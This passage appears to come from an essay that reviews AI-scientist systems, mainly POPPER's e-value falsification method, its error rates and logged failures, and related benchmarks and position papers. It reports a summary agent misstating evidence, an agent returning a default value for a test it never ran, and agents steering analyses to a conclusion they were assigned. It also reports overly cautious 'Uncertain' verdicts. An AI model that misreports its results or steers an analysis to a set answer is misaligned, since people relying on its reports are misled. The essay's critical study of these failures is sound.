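If there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and $e$ averages 1. Multiplying such values keeps the average at 1, provided each test is valid given the earlier ones. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 10 at most 10% of the time, so POPPER should validate at most 10% of false hypotheses. This holds even though the system stops as soon as the product reaches 10. Ordinary p-values don't give this protection, because someone who keeps testing until one looks significant will eventually succeed.

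For ZAP70 the rounds went as follows:

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | Total multiplied by | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the ZAP70 protein and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Activity of ZAP70 that rises and falls with that of pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that affect both ZAP70 and the pathway | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
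| 4 | Rare ZAP70 variants in people with unusual immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues leave the third round blank and write that POPPER records a failed experiment and moves on. But the final total of 30.78 is possible only if the third round also halved the total, which would otherwise have been about 61.5.

This happened in a logged run on another gene, LCP2. The execution agent looked at a shortened list of genes, wrongly concluded that LCP2 and interleukin-2 were missing from the data, and returned a default p-value of 1.0 for the test it couldn't perform. The test therefore counted as much as a clear negative result, even though it never ran. Such defaults only lower the total, so they don't endanger the 10% limit, but they make POPPER more likely to miss a true hypothesis.

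### The hypothesis that POPPER rejects

When the total reaches 10, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2 and accepts the scientist's hypothesis. In the slides *POPPER*, Jin (2025), one of the system's developers, describes the tests as implications of the null hypothesis. Jin adds that the team follows Popper's account of testing but not necessarily his wider view of what counts as science.

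A Popperian test would put the scientist's own claim at risk by working out what must happen if ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 and checking whether it happens. No single result can make POPPER reject that claim. The worst possible p-value halves the total, and a later test can make up for it with a p-value a quarter of the size otherwise needed. Even a p-value of 0.2, which most scientists would call a negative result, raises the total slightly.

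The size of the penalty also doesn't depend on how good the test was. In the earlier calculation, a negative hCG report with a 1% error rate divided the odds of ectopic pregnancy by 99. If POPPER were testing the hypothesis that the woman is pregnant, the same report could at most halve its total. The conversion depends on how surprising the result would be if she were not pregnant, and a negative result would not be surprising in that case. The test is decisive because a negative result would be very surprising if she were pregnant, but the formula doesn't take that into account.

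If a run ends below 10, the system has found too little evidence for the hypothesis, which is a reason to abstain. However, POPPER instructs the model that writes the final summary to answer "False" in that case, even if it believes the hypothesis is true. Someone who reads only the verdict can't tell whether the hypothesis failed good tests or the system never managed to test it.

The summary can also misstate the evidence. In the LCP2 run, the first two p-values were both 1.0. One came from the test that never ran, and the other came from a test that found no contact between LCP2 and the pathway. The summary described them as a strong correlation and significant physical interactions. The total was correct because a program had calculated it.

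### Error rates, and a comparison with nine people

Huang and colleagues took true hypotheses from published research in six fields and from laboratory experiments on genes that affect two immune proteins, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They produced false ones by shuffling columns of the data, which breaks the real relationships. The table gives the results for the three sets in that order:

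| Method | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 58.0%, 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61.0%, 89.7%, 71.7% |
| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74.1%, 80.0%, 65.0% |
| One agent that reasons and runs code | 7.8%, 0%, 0% | 38.3%, 1.0%, 2.0% |

POPPER kept false acceptance close to its 10% target and found far more true hypotheses than the single agent. But it failed to validate between 36% and 42% of the true ones. Both the relevance check and the e-values made a large difference, so the gain came from the design as well as the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

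POPPER's results also depended on the model it used. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. With OpenAI's o1, it accepted only 3.1% of them, but it also validated just 33.6% of the true ones. The mathematics was the same in every case, but the models differed in how well they met its conditions by proposing suitable tests and calculating correct p-values.

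Nine biologists and bioinformaticians then tested 18 of the interleukin-2 hypotheses, two each, using the same data. According to Jin's slides, POPPER and the participants both validated two-thirds of the true hypotheses. POPPER accepted 11.1% of the false ones and the participants accepted 22.2%, a difference of one hypothesis. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. With only nine true and nine false hypotheses, the study is too small to show that they are equally accurate, since a score of six out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 93%. Two of the participants described themselves as beginners in hypothesis testing.

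Even with a 10% limit on accepting false hypotheses, most of the accepted ones can be false. Suppose POPPER tests 1,000 gene hypotheses, of which 100 are true, at its interleukin-2 error rates. It would validate 58 true hypotheses and about 74 false ones, so more than half of its discoveries would be wrong. Huang and colleagues warn about this and point out that if every hypothesis submitted were false, every discovery would be false too. They suggest using the e-values to control the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false, but did not test this.

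### When a test doesn't follow from the null hypothesis

POPPER's guarantee assumes that if the null hypothesis is true, a test will come out positive only by chance. The test that decided the LCP2 run doesn't meet this condition. It checked whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissue than elsewhere, and its p-value of 0.00008 raised the total from 0.41 to 22.7. But many genes are active in immune tissue without regulating interleukin-2. In a run on a third gene, RAB39A, the design agent rejected the same kind of test for this reason.

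The relevance check is supposed to catch such tests, but the model is instructed to rate how strongly a result would support or undermine the hypothesis. A test can score well on that without following from the null hypothesis. Three of the paper's authors rated 90 proposed tests and considered 77% strongly relevant, while the model passed about 85%. In 128 runs that reached a wrong conclusion, the most common faults were misread p-values (35.9%), ineffective tests (28.1%) and tests that didn't follow from the null hypothesis (17.2%).

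Each e-value also has to come from fresh evidence, and Jin's slides list not reusing data as a condition. A run on the gene GRAP2 broke this condition. POPPER validated the hypothesis with a combined e-value of 20.9 after four tests, none with a p-value below 0.028. Three of the tests measured how GRAP2 and interleukin-2 activity vary together across the same tissues in the same dataset, first directly, then after adjusting for a gene that is active everywhere, and then against randomly chosen genes. The other test only recorded whether each gene was switched on in those tissues. The strongest result alone would have given an e-value of 3.0. The benchmark lists the hypothesis as true, so POPPER was right, but it passed the threshold by counting much the same evidence four times.

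The measured error rates may understate the effect of these faults, because shuffling the data can destroy misleading associations along with meaningful ones. A harder test would use real data on genes that are active in immune cells but are known not to affect interleukin-2.

### Instructions to criticise can push errors either way

Statistical thresholds are only one way to make AI-generated claims more reliable. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined groups of agents that propose scientific claims, criticise them and try to refute them. It used five models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea is new.

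With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the process made the verdicts too cautious. The models often answered "Uncertain" when they could have accepted a true claim. The benchmark counts these answers as false negatives, though they are abstentions and a person could still review the claim. In many conditions, the researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false, because the system accepted no claims.

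GPT-5.4 made the opposite error by accepting nearly every claim, and 75% of the claims it accepted were false. That figure depends on the test set as much as on the model. A system that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test set, so about three-quarters of the claims must have been false. If half of the claims had been false, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of about 50%.

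The benchmark's abstract gives no other error rates and omits the number of claims, so the size of these effects is hard to judge. It also reports that letting a model repeatedly refine its own claims raised the false discovery rate for every model, and concludes that pipeline design alone cannot remove such biases. POPPER's results also show that the model matters, but a relevance check and a better way of combining evidence can cut false acceptance by more than two-thirds without changing the model.

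### More tests, but hardly more discoveries

POPPER starts with a stated hypothesis, whereas *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to find the right hypothesis themselves. Its simulated world has five areas with different machinery. A tutorial teaches that every visible object is a separate individual with its own rate of activity, and this theory fits all the tutorial's examples. In fact, objects that share a hidden label are one individual and take turns to act. Each area shows anomalies that an agent can attribute to a local cause, such as a shortage of capacity or a priority list. The agent has 200 actions to investigate and must then predict the outcome of an intervention it has never seen.

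Li and colleagues tried three additions to a basic agent. Self-critique periodically rewrites a summary of the best current explanation and its problems. The falsification version keeps several rival explanations with their predicted outcomes, and screens the agent's next test by which of them it could refute. This is nearer to Platt's strong inference than POPPER is. The third version, evolution, repeatedly alters a set of candidate explanations and keeps those that best fit past events. They ran five models with each addition and counted how many of 18 possible findings the agents both gathered evidence for and stated correctly:

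| Addition | Extra findings out of 18 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.55 |
| Falsification | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 |
| Evolution | 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

The experiment detected no advantage for falsification over self-critique, although falsification needed about twenty times as many extra calls to the model. Agents made no intervention in 18 of 39 episodes without falsification, compared with 5 of 39 with it. They ran the tests they were asked for but learned little more from them.

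The wider experiment suggests why. Across eleven models with the basic agent, agents that weren't given a better theory rejected the tutorial's theory in their notes in 46% of episodes on average. No agent proposed the hidden label in any of those episodes. Lakatos would have recognised the problem, since a refutation leaves an investigator stuck if every available replacement uses the old theory's terms. When Li and colleagues gave agents an outline of the correct theory, interventions roughly tripled and the agents made about one extra finding, a larger gain than any of the three additions produced.

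Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, running in their makers' own agent software, made 7.6 and 7.1 findings per episode, compared with 3.5 for the basic agents on the same cases. Neither predicted the final intervention exactly within 200 actions. Fable 5.1 did so once when given 600 actions, the outline and pre-assembled evidence.

### The case for adversarial agents

Two position papers from 2026 argue that AI scientists need more opposition. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) worry that agents can now produce publishable analyses faster than anyone can check them. A coding agent gets quick feedback because faulty code fails its tests, but when an agent analyses a fixed dataset, the data provide no such check, so it can keep changing the analysis until it finds a pattern.

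In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other was told to find no relationship. Both had to use methods that a researcher could defend. The first agent found that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, $p = 0.0006$). The second found no significant relationship ($p = 0.855$).

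The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its estimate for an extra 1 nmol/L. Converted to an extra 10 nmol/L, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent found no evidence of a relationship, but it did not rule out the small one the first agent reported. By Mayo's standard of severity, the second analysis was a poor test of the first claim, because it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

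Fa and Culjak propose that every such analysis should come with the best available attempt to refute it, and that journals should encourage reviewers to have agents try to refute a paper's main claim. They argue that if agents make analysis almost effortless, the same is true of attempts at refutation. But their second agent is in effect the adversary they recommend, and it used defensible choices to reach the answer it was told to reach. An agent told to refute a claim can do the same to a true one, so someone still has to judge whether the attempt was a fair test.

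The claim about vitamin D would still pass even under POPPER's arithmetic, because the two p-values convert to e-values of about 20.4 and 0.54, whose product is 11. POPPER's guarantee doesn't apply here because the first agent could search for an analysis that gave the desired result. POPPER prevents this by hiding the data from the agent that designs the test. Reviewers' agents would need the same precaution.

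Fa and Culjak mainly object that POPPER has so far only reanalysed existing data. They cite its false acceptance of RAB39A. The test was meant to check whether variants near that gene affect immune traits linked to interleukin-2, but the execution agent looked at variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in one type of white blood cell. Fa and Culjak want agents to design experiments that separate competing explanations, and eventually to run them in automated laboratories. UltraDiscovery supports only part of this argument, because most of its agents failed to find the right explanation even though they could intervene in their world.

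*Against Homogeneous Consensus* focuses more on which explanations get considered. It argues that language models trained to be coherent and agreeable reinforce the dominant scientific view, and proposes lasting disagreement between a Proposer that follows the consensus and a Challenger that tries to falsify it. In an illustrative simulation about the causes of Alzheimer's disease, agents using this design raised the hypothesis that infections contribute to the disease, which the consensus-driven agents had ignored.

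Adding a neglected hypothesis to the list is useful, but the simulation doesn't show that infection causes Alzheimer's disease, or that a Challenger's suggestions are right more often than other minority views. The agents in UltraDiscovery's falsification condition also kept rival explanations, but this added little. A Challenger would have to supply the kind of idea those agents lacked, and the paper's call for different explanatory models is at least aimed at that problem.

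### Exact refutations and noisy ones

Experimental results are rarely as clear as those of a program's test suite. *RSI for Science* describes the typical check in empirical science as noisy, delayed, costly and sometimes destructive, unlike a compiler or a theorem checker. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show both kinds of check in one study, *Auditing Discovery Claims*.

Chen and colleagues examined a program that designs RNA, a molecule that folds as the letters in its strand pair with one another. In simple folds the pairs nest like brackets, but in a pseudoknot they cross, so the first letter might pair with the third and the second with the fourth. One widely used folding program writes its predictions with a single type of bracket, which can't represent crossing pairs. The folding program therefore can't confirm any pseudoknot design, and they could establish this with certainty before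 running an experiment.

That refutation is exact because it concerns the program's possible outputs. Whether a new design would really fold into a pseudoknot is an empirical question, and they used three other prediction programs to address it. The design method succeeded on 43 of 60 targets according to the predictor it had been optimised against, but only one of the 60 passed all three of the others.

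Requiring all three predictors to agree gives each one a veto, which may reject designs that would work. In earlier research by the same group, the share of pseudoknot designs judged successful ranged from 15% to 60% depending on the predictor. A comparison on the same 43 targets gives better evidence that the first score was inflated. A predictor not used in the optimisation approved 2 of the method's designs and 26 of those from an established method, so it was not rejecting everything. The three predictors also share assumptions about the energy of RNA folds, and two of them tend to agree, so a design that all three approve could still be wrong.

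An exact check can refute a hypothesis only if someone finds a case that fails it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether models could find inputs that expose the errors in incorrect programs from coding competitions. Running the program shows whether such an input works. The best models of early 2025 found one for fewer than 9% of the programs, although their ratings implied that they could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch. Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap shows that a model can be good at solving problems and still be poor at refuting wrong solutions.

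Chen and colleagues also used experiments to test their own explanations. Some design programs written by AI models did better than the one written by a person, and the researchers looked for features that might explain why. Four times they found a plausible explanation with strong statistical support. Each time, the explanation failed when they changed the feature and compared the result with a control they had chosen in advance. By their account, the usual statistical analysis alone would have produced two false explanations with convincing p-values.
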